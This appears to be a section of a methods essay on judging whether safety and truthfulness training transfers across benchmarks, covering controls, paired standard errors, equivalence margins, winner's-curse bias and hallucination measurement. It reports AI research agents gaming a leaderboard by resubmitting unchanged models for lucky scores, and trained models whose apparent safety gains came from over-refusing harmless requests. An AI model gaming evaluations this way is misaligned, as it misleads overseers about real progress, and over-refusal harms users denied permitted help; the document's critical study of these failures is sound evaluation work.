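Keeping the held-out tests private prevents the developer from using failures on them to repair the training. But a faulty scoring program may then go unnoticed until the end, so the team should try the program on older models first. Private questions are also harder for outsiders to criticize. Once the developer has seen the results and started another round of training, the same tests are no longer fully held out, and the next comparison may need new ones.

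### Train a control model

In a good study of memory training, the comparison group spends the same amount of time on another activity. Otherwise, attention from the researchers, practice with computers or the expectation of improving could explain the results. Expectation is less of a concern with models, but any training can change how a model follows instructions, how much it writes and how readily it answers.

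The control is another copy of the original model, trained for the same number of steps with the same settings but on data unrelated to truthfulness. If that data is also multiple-choice, the control also removes the effect of practice with the format. Suppose the original model scores 60 percent on benchmark B, the control 64 and the truthfulness-trained model 66. Four points of the 6-point gain would then come from training in general, and only 2 from the truthfulness data.

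Adding a control roughly doubles the amount of training required. The control data is also hard to choose. If it happened to teach some truthfulness, the comparison would understate the real effect, and if its format differed from that of the main training data, the comparison would not remove the effect of format.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows how much practice with a test's format can affect scores even when no test question leaks. A developer might, for example, include many questions and answers in a model's initial training data. The researchers call such practice training on the test task, and regard it as legitimate or at least unavoidable. They compared 56 base models on MMLU, a knowledge exam, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. For the same amount of computing in initial training, models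 from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones.

The researchers then trained every model on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterward, the newer models led by only half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

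A before-and-after experiment supports their explanation. They gave this practice to copies of older models, which then led the unpracticed versions by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. After both groups received further practice, the leads fell to 0.6 points.

The researchers also changed the format of two other benchmarks. In the usual version, a model's answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the options and asked models to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memorized questions would not easily explain this, because both versions used the same questions. These models are now old, so the sizes of the leads may not hold for current models, but practice with any new format could produce leads in the same way.

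*Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. It reports that equal practice raised the average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Practice material can be hard to find, and the choice of material affects scores. Wang and Heckel trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points. Their method needs only one question with a known answer. The model practices on that question, then on the benchmark's other questions without their answers, and is rewarded when its response matches its most common one. On GSM8K, this took 6.6 times as long as testing a small model, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning. The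 method can also fail badly. When they skipped the question with the known answer on a medical benchmark, one model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93 percent of its responses after training.

Giving every model the same practice before testing would also remove a common incentive to train for the leaderboard. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyzes competition between developers as a game. Under current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer could always do better by changing strategy alone. With equal practice, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the ranking matches the models' underlying quality.

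For truthfulness, the practice questions should be neutral and in the benchmark's format. If practice rewarded models for rejecting misconceptions, it could make the original model more truthful too, and the correction would erase a real difference. Zhang and colleagues describe equal practice as a way to measure what models can achieve after adaptation, and still recommend direct testing to measure performance in deployment. Someone who wants to know how often users will receive false answers should therefore test the model as users will get it.

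### Calculate the noise and repeat the training

A change is often harder to measure than a level, because the change is small and both measurements contain noise. In the national school test that Reardon and colleagues studied, each state's sample for a grade and subject has about 1,750 pupils. Even so, the reliability of two-year changes was 0.49, so about half of the variation between states in those changes was noise.

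Developers can reduce noise by giving both models the same questions. Suppose the trained model and the control answer 1,000 questions. On 60 of them the trained model is right and the control wrong, and on 40 the reverse is true. The gain is 20 questions out of 1,000, or 2 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gain would typically vary with another sample of questions, is

standard error = √((share improved + share worsened − gain²) / number of questions)

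This gives √((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 0.010, or about 1 point. The 95 percent interval runs from just above 0 to just under 4 points. An exact test gives a slightly less favorable result. If each of the 100 changed answers were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur 5.7 percent of the time. The developer has only weak evidence of a gain.

The standard error of the gain depends on the total number of answers that changed. If 160 of 1,000 answers improved and 140 worsened, the gain would still be 2 points, but its standard error would be 1.7 points. If the models had instead answered separate sets of 1,000 questions and scored 70 and 72 percent, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and reducing it to 1 point without pairing would take four times as many questions. A developer should therefore publish how many answers changed in each direction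 along with the two scores.

The formula assumes that questions are independent. If a benchmark has ten questions about each article, and changes on questions about the same article correlate at 0.1, the standard error rises by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 1.4. Random variation in a model's responses also adds changes unrelated to training, as in Xu and colleagues' test of an unchanged model. Averaging several responses to each question reduces this noise.

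None of this covers variation between training runs. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so the same method with a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Suppose the developer trains five pairs of models, each pair with its own seed, and the truthfulness-trained models beat their controls by 4.0, 1.0, 3.0, 0.5 and 1.5 points. The average gain is 2.0 points, half of what the developer would have reported from the first pair alone. The standard error is 0.65, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.2 to 3.8.

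Five pairs require ten training runs, which may be practical only for a smaller model. Two pairs would be much less informative, because the interval would be the average plus or minus 12.7 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for five pairs. All the pairs share the same questions, so the interval describes the method's effect on those questions. To account for variation in both seeds and questions, the developer can repeatedly draw random samples of both from the results and recalculate the gain each time.

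### Show that a score did not change

Under several of the plan's predictions, a score should hardly move, and a developer may also want to show that a gain failed to transfer. A nonsignificant change is not enough to show either. Suppose benchmark C has 200 questions, and after training 15 answers improve and 15 worsen. The net change is zero, but its standard error is 2.7 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from −5.4 to 5.4. The true gain could be 5 points, nearly as large as the observed gain on B.

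To show that a change is negligible, the developer chooses an equivalence margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. The developer then runs two tests to check whether the true change is above the lower margin and below the upper one. With a 5 percent error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90 percent interval lies within the margins. For C, that interval runs from −4.5 to 4.5. The result passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 2, so the developer must choose the margin before seeing the data.

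The developer should base the margin on the claim being tested. The plan predicted a gain of at least 5 points on the written test. If that test gave the same result as C, the developer could conclude that the gain fell short of the prediction, but not that it was zero. The plan allows over-refusal to change by only 2 points, and 200 harmless requests would be far too few to check that. If 15 percent of answers change and the true average change is zero, the developer needs about 3,200 requests for an 80 percent chance of showing that the average change is within 2 points of zero.

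A change can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. The 2-point gain on 1,000 questions has a 90 percent interval from 0.4 to 3.6. If the developer had set a margin of 5 points, the gain would be detectable but too small to matter.

Comparing significance levels across benchmarks is misleading. Suppose one benchmark rises by 2.5 points and another by 1.5, each with a standard error of 1 point. Only the first gain is significant, but the difference between them is 1 point with a standard error of 1.4, so there is little evidence that training affected the two benchmarks differently. The developer should test that difference directly.

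Even a narrow interval around zero is little evidence that truthfulness stayed the same if the benchmark can't detect an improvement. The original model may already score near the maximum, or the scoring program may reject correct answers. Before training, the developer can check the benchmark by instructing the model to answer carefully in one run and to repeat popular misconceptions in another. If the scores hardly differ, the benchmark is unlikely to detect a change in truthfulness after training.

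## Training on one benchmark or on several: a direct test

A developer can guide training with a single benchmark and keep the others to check for transfer, or guide it with several at once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried both in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. They mainly wanted to find out whether AI can do this kind of research, but their results are also relevant to when a gain transfers.

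### How the search worked

For each behavior, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any result. It then trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five optimized benchmarks and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could see. The agents tried 151 to 221 methods for each of nine behaviors and 44 for the tenth.

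The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the questions. The rules barred them from training on benchmark data or on a stronger model's answers, and another model checked their code for violations. For each behavior, the researchers also kept one held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about. It had to test the same kind of failure in new material. For example, the held-out benchmark for deception covered only lying under pressure, because lying when instructed to is a different kind of failure.

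The researchers then audited selected models with Petri, an open-source testing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, held conversations with each trained model, and rated the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) also rejected any method that clearly damaged general capability, which was tested with 200 to 300 questions each on broad knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95 percent interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, a method failed only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. The instruction-following score fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, so the training probably did some damage. The first version of the paper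 said that the methods preserved general capability, which the researchers later changed to "largely preserving".

### Headroom closed and the geometric mean

The benchmarks had different starting scores, so Chen and colleagues converted each gain to headroom closed, the share of the distance to a perfect score that training covered. They then combined the values for each behavior with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the three values. If the score on any benchmark does not improve, the combined score is zero.

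| Headroom closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 80%, 8%, 2% | 30% | 11% |
| 40%, 15%, 0% (the invented case) | 18% | 0% |

An agent therefore gains most by working on its weakest benchmark. In the second row, raising 2 percent to 4 percent lifts the geometric mean from 10.9 to 13.7 percent, while raising 80 percent to 82 percent lifts it by only 0.1 points. But a lucky gain on the weakest benchmark lifts the mean as much as a real one. If that benchmark has 200 questions and the original model got half of them right, just two more right answers close another 2 percent of the headroom.

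### Training on one benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues ran one team of agents against a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the headroom on that benchmark. On two benchmarks not used in the search, it closed −11.9 and 2.0 percent, so the trained model did worse than the original on one of them. The researchers concluded that the method had fitted superficial features of the first benchmark rather than fixing the failure itself.

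That conclusion is too strong. A chart in the paper's first version includes a fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, which the discussion of this experiment leaves out. The method closed 69.4 percent of the headroom there, almost as much as on the benchmark that guided the search. InjecAgent was the held-out benchmark for prompt injection, and it has a different format, testing agents that use software tools. The two benchmarks without a gain both come from one collection, Tensor Trust. The method may have taught a real but partial resistance that InjecAgent and the guiding benchmark test but Tensor Trust doesn't. A developer who had checked only InjecAgent or only Tensor Trust would have reported either nearly perfect transfer or none, depending on which they chose.

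The evidence from jailbreaks is broader. Three teams of eight agents worked on one benchmark each. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453, of which 405 passed the checks on capability and over-refusal. Taking each agent's best method, the median gain was 69.3 percent of the headroom for the HarmBench team, 24.2 percent for the JailbreakBench team and 79.2 percent for the StrongREJECT team. The researchers then measured three other scores for each team's winning method. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team.

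An average near zero can hide large changes in opposite directions, and these three scores didn't all measure the same thing. In the web version of the paper, Chen and colleagues explain that one was the share of harmless requests that the model answered. A model that became safer but more reluctant to help could therefore also average zero. For each team's winner, however, one score rose and two fell. Since only one score measured helpfulness, at least one of the two unseen safety scores must have fallen every time.

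The check on over-refusal also exposed gains that were largely or wholly false. The table compares methods that passed it with methods that failed.

| Optimized benchmark | Headroom closed, accepted methods | Headroom closed, methods rejected for over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 43.1% | 95.2% |

In the worst case, a trained model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests, but the researchers required at least 58 percent. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have preferred the rejected methods by a wide margin.

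These experiments don't isolate the effect of the number of benchmarks. The single-benchmark jailbreak teams had more agents than the main teams, and only one team worked on prompt injection. A cleaner test would give several teams the same number of attempts to optimize for one, two or three benchmarks, then score all the winners on the same unseen benchmarks.

### Training on several benchmarks

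In the main experiment, the agents found methods that improved every optimized benchmark for all ten behaviors. The percentages in the table are geometric means for the best method.

| Behavior | Headroom closed | What the held-out benchmark used |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Text-adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
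| Prompt injection | 79% | Agents with software tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Unfamiliar jailbreaks, graded differently |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another law, from a benchmark already in use |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from a benchmark already in use |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
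| Sycophancy | 26% | Longer conversations from another dataset |

For all ten behaviors, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If training had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, ten out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 times. This is good evidence that some of the effect of training transferred, though it doesn't show how much. The held-out tests also varied in how much they differed from the original ones. The new games for power seeking came from the same benchmark as the old ones, so that result is near transfer, while the test of prompt injection used a new format.

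The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. At both sizes, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in the Petri audits for almost every combination of behavior and conversation length.

For the audits and larger models, the researchers used whichever of each behavior's leading methods had the highest held-out score. They acknowledge that the held-out benchmark was then no longer an independent test of that method, and they treat Petri as the real test. The bias from this selection is probably small. If they chose among three equally good methods, the best held-out score would be about 0.85 standard errors too high on average, or 3 points on a benchmark of 200 questions. The ten-out-of-ten result doesn't have this bias, because it uses the leaderboard's top method regardless of held-out scores.

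The study had no control model with the same amount of unrelated training, so some of each gain could come from training in general. The audits offer some evidence against this. One of the methods ranked worst on deception left the model slightly more deceptive than before, so training alone was evidently not enough to reduce deception.

The small size of the models is a more serious limit. The researchers picked models with a lot of room to improve, and most of the larger ones had at most 14 billion parameters. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 search for data to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a production model. After more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Petri's ratings guided the search, so they can't also serve as held-out evidence.

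### The best of 150 attempts

A search this large will find some methods that merely got lucky. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each score has a 99.53 percent chance of being less than 2.6 standard errors too high. The chance that all 150 are below that level is 0.9953^150, or about one half. The top-scoring method will therefore typically look about 2.6 standard errors better than it is.

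Suppose a model gets about half the questions right on each of four benchmarks with 200 questions each. The standard error of each score is 3.5 points, or 7 percent of the 50-point headroom. Averaging over four independent benchmarks halves this to 3.5 percent of the headroom, and a geometric mean behaves similarly when the four gains are about equal. The winner would then look about 9 percentage points better than it is, so if every method really closed 30 percent of the headroom, the winner would appear to close about 39 percent.

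Two things reduce the bias. All the methods face the same questions, so an easy set raises every score and gives no method an advantage. If half of the error variance is shared in this way, the 9 points fall to about 6.5. Real differences between methods also help, because the winner is then more likely to have won on merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for this, which for 150 candidates becomes:

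expected overstatement = 2.6 × noise² / √(noise² + true spread²)

Here noise is the standard error that the methods don't share, and true spread is the standard deviation of their real quality. With noise of 3.5 and no true spread, selection bias is again 9 points. With a true spread of 10, it falls to 3. Selection bias therefore can't explain gains of 40 to 96 percent, but it could easily change which of several good methods ranks first.

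Hu and Tang also measured the bias in experiments where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher. When the researchers used 16 questions to compare versions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 fresh questions. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In one set of 16-question runs that started from a good instruction, the models appeared to gain 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but accuracy on fresh questions fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used average about 200 questions, which is near the end of this range where the bias was smaller.

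The simplest remedy is to measure the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it. In simulations from *Valuing Winners* (2026), this brought the bias close to zero, while selecting and measuring on the same data did worst when samples were small and the candidates nearly tied. New questions don't remove the noise, though. When Hu and Tang rescored the first and last instructions on 64 new questions, the estimated gain was right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points.

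Someone who knows about this bias can exploit it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best. Similarly, some of Chen and colleagues' agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. This happened in 26 of the 39 attempts that the researchers classed as cheating, out of 1,601 in total. One agent described resubmitting as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard by luck, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

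The number of attempts also affects the comparison with people. Anthropic, which develops Claude and hosted the work, reports that the agents' best method for deception closed 82 percent of the headroom, while methods proposed by six safety researchers averaged 20 percent. This compares the best of 163 attempts with an average of six, and the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score. Part of the agents' advantage is real, since a longer search finds better methods, but Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat the comparison as a direct contest.

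### Why the winners did little better in audits than average methods

For two behaviors, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations for each method.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception, audit rating | Prompt injection, audit rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
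| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The methods in the middle achieved nearly all of the improvement. For deception, the winning method's rating was 0.2 worse than the middle method's, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.7 better to 1.1 worse. A developer can take a large rise on these benchmarks as a sign of safer behavior in new situations, but a further rise near the top is much weaker evidence.

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for why audit ratings appear to level off. The benchmarks may be useful only up to a point, after which higher scores no longer correspond to anything the audits measure. The small models, trained for only 30 minutes, may already be about as safe as they can become without losing capability. Or audit ratings may keep improving with the logarithm of the benchmark score, which would look like flattening on a linear scale. With only four methods for each behavior,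 the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Selection bias may also play a part, since some of the top method's lead on the leaderboard is probably luck that an audit wouldn't reproduce. The researchers could test this with little effort by rescoring the top and middle methods on new benchmark questions. If the lead shrank, luck would explain part of the pattern. If it remained, they could try the same methods on larger models with more training, which should ease any limit that came from using small models.

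### Does moving several benchmarks require a genuine change?

Chen and colleagues argue that benchmarks from different sources, with different framings, can improve together only if the model's behavior really changes. The geometric mean does block one kind of false gain, because a trick that works on only one benchmark leaves the combined score at or near zero. But a change that helps every benchmark raises the combined score whatever its cause. In terms of the weighted sum used earlier, training on several benchmarks stops rewarding a part unique to one of them but still rewards everything they share, which can include caution or a style that graders like.

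Another of their experiments shows this. For a week, 12 agents trained a model with 32 billion parameters to improve on ten behaviors at once, using Petri ratings as the score. The combined score was the share of behaviors that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the headroom closed on those behaviors. The best accepted version scored 22 percent. Another version scored 48 percent and beat it on nine of the ten behaviors, but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. Its average over-refusal rating rose from 1.01 before training to 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is equivalent to flatly refusing a harmless request in about one conversation in ten. Some of its gains may still have been real, but broad improvement alone couldn't establish that.

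In that run, 69 of the 73 rejections involved over-refusal. A similar run on a model with 72 billion parameters produced 12 rejected versions that outscored the best accepted one, and all 12 refused too much. Even the accepted winner in the smaller run had a slightly higher over-refusal rating than the original model and only just passed. This is predictable, because choosing the highest score among versions that pass a limit favors whatever the limit still allows. These runs also included a check for evaluation awareness.

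The benchmarks in a set are also less independent than their number suggests. All three for deception are parts of MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier, and the five for hallucination come from two sources. A benchmark had to differ from the others in its set in at least one of four respects: subject, how its data was produced, scoring method, or type of interaction. Two benchmarks in the same set could therefore share a scoring method.

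Shared scoring is a particular concern when language models do the grading. If training taught a model to sound careful and principled, and graders rewarded that tone, scores could rise on every model-graded benchmark and in the audit conversations, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated. Some of the benchmarks use fixed scoring rules instead, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers could check for it by having people rate a sample of the audit conversations without knowing which model produced them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that when AI systems do safety research, errors shared by many results can add up to an overconfident safety assessment, even if no system intends to mislead.

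Sycophancy can be used to test whether the benchmarks in one set move together. The researchers repeated that search under different restrictions and reported how much of the headroom the best method closed on two of the three benchmarks.

| Methods allowed | Feedback | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 37.0% | 1.1% |
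| The same, plus training to match a copy of the original model | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any permitted method | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Between the last two rows, the gain on feedback grew by about a tenth, while the gain on advice more than doubled. If a single trait explained both gains, they would have grown roughly in proportion. Headroom isn't a perfectly linear scale, and each row comes from a single search, but the figures fit better with two behaviors that training can change separately. The combined score for the last row was 26 percent, which implies that the method closed only about 8 percent of the headroom on the third benchmark.

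The clearest counterexample, also from sycophancy, is a method that improved three benchmarks at once with almost no effect on how the model behaved in new conversations. It was the best method from another search, which accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel. It closed 34 percent of the headroom on the optimized benchmarks, compared with 23 percent for the standard search after a similar number of attempts. In the audits, it did worse than the standard method and hardly better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the novel and standard methods both closed 41 percent of the headroom, but the novel one was far safer in the audits. Each search was run only once, so the contrast might not recur.

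## Hallucination: telling fewer errors from fewer claims

A model can improve its scores on several hallucination benchmarks at once by being more cautious. It can abstain, give shorter answers, or hedge ("it may have been 1923") if the scoring rule excuses hedged errors.

### Errors against right answers

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After training it gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its errors have halved, and its accuracy on the questions it attempts has risen from 60 to 71 percent.

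To judge this result, the developer needs to know how well the untrained model could have done by abstaining on 30 questions. For most models, the developer can roughly estimate confidence in each answer, such as from the probability the model assigns to it or how often the model repeats it over several runs. The developer could then rank the untrained model's answers by confidence and discard the lowest 30.

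| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Untrained, 30 random answers discarded | 42 | 28 | 60% |
| Trained model | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Untrained, 30 least confident answers discarded | 52 | 18 | 74% |

The trained model is better than chance at identifying which answers to withhold. But in this example the untrained model was already better at this, and the developer could have used that ability without any training.

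Repeating the calculation for every possible number of abstentions gives a curve of errors against usefulness, from 60 right and 40 wrong down to no answers. Making a model more cautious moves it along this curve, which reduces right answers as well as errors. Improving the curve means getting more right answers for the same number of errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that many claims of reduced hallucination amount to moving along the curve, and asks researchers to publish the whole curve instead of one point.

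The shape of the curve depends on discrimination, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A perfectly calibrated model can still fail to discriminate, because it can have the same confidence in every answer. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with 25 errors per 100 questions and discrimination of 0.71. To get down to 5 errors, it had to withhold 52 percent of its right answers, leaving about 36 of 75. With discrimination of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28 percent. Published values for factual questions mostly lie between these two, though many come from older models such as GPT-4.

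In the worked example, the untrained model keeps 52 right answers and 18 wrong ones, which corresponds to discrimination of about 0.81 if confidence is normally distributed within each group. If its discrimination were 0.71, it would keep about 49 right and 21 wrong, and the trained model would be slightly ahead. The same training result can therefore lie above or below the curve, depending on how well the untrained model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

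A model can improve its curve by learning more facts or by getting better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress has come from learning more facts, and conjecture that recognizing what it doesn't know is inherently difficult for a model. They propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations, so that a model can hedge a doubtful answer instead of withholding it. This helps only if the model hedges selectively, because a model that adds "I think" to every answer makes no confident errors but gives users no way to tell which answers to doubt. Their test is whether the model hedges when it would give conflicting answers if asked again.

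### Saying less about a picture

When answers contain several claims, a model can reduce the share of answers with an error by making fewer claims, without abstaining. Suppose a model names eight objects in each picture it describes, and each object has a 5 percent chance of not being there. About 34 percent of its descriptions will contain an invented object. If it names only five objects, the figure falls to about 23 percent, although each claim is just as likely to be wrong.

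Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, looked for this effect in vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. They tested six methods on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The methods intervene while the model writes, without retraining it, for example by favoring words that depend on the picture. The researchers paired each measure of hallucination with a measure of how much the model said. On CHAIR, which uses photographs of everyday scenes, they measured how much the model said by recall, the share of the objects in the photograph that it mentioned. On AMBER, a similar benchmark, they used coverage, defined in much the same way.

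On one of the models, LLaVA-NeXT, hallucination correlated with recall at 0.73 and with coverage at 0.70, so the versions that made fewer errors tended to mention fewer real objects. But each correlation is calculated from seven points, the unmodified model and six methods, and both 95 percent intervals would include zero even if the points were independent. Two of the methods increased hallucination on both benchmarks, and they account for much of the correlation.

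The individual CHAIR scores are more informative.

| Model and method | Captions with an invented object | Share of mentions that are invented | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, unmodified | 33.0% | 9.1% | 64.7% |
| with CAAC | 30.0% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| with CEI | 30.6% | 9.8% | 64.5% |
| with AFTER | 25.8% | 9.3% | 62.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, unmodified | 46.6% | 14.8% | 79.6% |
| with CAAC | 38.2% | 12.1% | 74.4% |
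| with CEI | 31.0% | 9.5% | 68.6% |
| InstructBLIP, unmodified | 50.8% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| with AFTER | 30.6% | 7.6% | 69.4% |

On LLaVA-NeXT, AFTER produced the largest fall in captions with an error, but the share of invented mentions rose slightly. Naming fewer objects could produce that result. CAAC and CEI kept recall almost unchanged on this model, as a real improvement should, but their gains were only about 3 points on 500 pictures. On LLaVA-1.5 their gains were much larger, but recall fell by 5 and 11 points.

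Fazli and colleagues call the general pattern "risk suppression", but that seems too harsh for some of these results. With AFTER, InstructBLIP's share of invented mentions halved while recall fell by 6 points. Naming fewer objects at random would have left that share unchanged, so the method must have removed mostly false ones. To find out whether it also improved the curve, someone would have to delete the unmodified model's least confident objects until recall fell to 69.4 percent, then compare the errors.

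AFTER also improved on both measures in one case, AMBER with LLaVA-1.5, where hallucination fell by 1 point and coverage rose by 2.7. However, a component of AFTER was trained on AMBER data, so AMBER isn't a held-out benchmark for it.

The researchers also ran MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about pictures, to see whether the gains carried over to broader abilities. Overall scores changed by between −3.7 and +1.8 points, and no method improved more than one of the three models by a clear margin. Some scores in individual subjects changed more. One method, AGLA, raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points and lowered its science and technology score by 10.4.

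Mathematics and science scores can show whether a method did damage, but they are a poor test of whether it improved visual grounding, which is how well a model's statements match the picture. A model may read a triangle's labels correctly and still fail to find the missing angle. The models were also mostly guessing. With four options, chance is 25 percent, and the unmodified models scored between 18 and 31 percent in the two subjects. AGLA scored 14.8 percent in science, so far below chance that the scoring program may have been unable to tell which option some answers chose. Each subject has only 250 questions, so if 30 percent of answers changed, the standard error of a difference in scores would be 3.5 points.

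Fine-grained perception is a fairer test because its questions are about visual details. On this test, 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method scored lower than the unmodified model, and the average change across all 18 was −1.5 points. This is weak evidence of harm, since the combinations share questions and baselines and the unmodified models scored only 27 to 32 percent. It is better evidence that the gains on CHAIR and AMBER didn't come with a general improvement in visual perception.

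### Which errors a model learns to refuse

Training a model to say "I don't know" can work well for one kind of error and fail for another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unassociated errors from associated ones. If a model invents a birthplace for a person it knows nothing about, the error is unassociated. If it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the error is associated, because the model has learned a strong link between the two and applied it to the wrong question.

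Researchers asked the models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in a public database. To classify each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name inside the model. They called the error "associated" if this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for right answers.

They then trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. They trained a second version to refuse questions that had produced associated errors instead. They tested each version on 200 new questions of each kind.

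The first version refused 82 percent of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28 percent of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5 percent of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. For associated errors, the training moved the model along the curve without improving the curve, because the model refused these questions about as often as those it had answered correctly. The second version did poorly on both kinds of error, refusing 33 percent of the questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5 percent of those that had led to unassociated ones.

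Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how the model produces its answers. The model draws on learned information about the person in much the same way whether it recalls a true fact or follows a misleading association, so the resulting internal states overlap. When it has little information to draw on, the states form a separate cluster, which training can link to a refusal. Consistent with this, a simple classifier trained on Llama's internal states told unassociated errors from right answers with discrimination of 0.93, but only 0.69 for associated errors.

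The mix of errors in a benchmark therefore affects the apparent size of a gain. For the least-known people in the study, 5 percent of Llama's answers were right and 94 percent were unassociated errors. For the best-known, 52 percent were right, 34 percent were unassociated errors and 14 percent were associated errors. If the first version's refusal rates held in both groups, errors would fall by 81 percent for the least-known people and 66 percent for the best-known. It would also lose 15 right answers per 100 questions about the best-known people. A benchmark of popular misconceptions probably contains many associated errors, so a gain on questions about obscure people might hardly transfer to it.

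The experiment was small, with about 2,000 training examples, and covered only short questions about people. More varied training might separate associated errors from facts better.

### Training a model to reject false details

Some training has reduced errors without making the model say less. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of vision-language models, which often accept a false detail when a question also contains several true ones. For example, a model may agree that a picture shows a car with a chrome bumper when the bumper is yellow.

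In the two FINER benchmarks, every question has a true version and a false version, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always rejects the question therefore scores zero. The researchers then trained four models on pairs of better and worse answers to similar questions, using pictures from a different source. The table shows the results for the largest model, InternVL-3.5 with 14 billion parameters.

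| Benchmark | Before | After | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINER, questions about relations between objects | 47.0 | 71.2 | 46% |
| HaloQuest, open questions, many of them misleading | 65.0 | 71.0 | 17% |
| DASH, whether an object is present | 55.8 | 61.3 | 12% |
| AMBER, yes-or-no questions | 88.0 | 89.4 | 12% |
| HallusionBench, visual illusions and misleading text | 69.5 | 71.2 | 6% |
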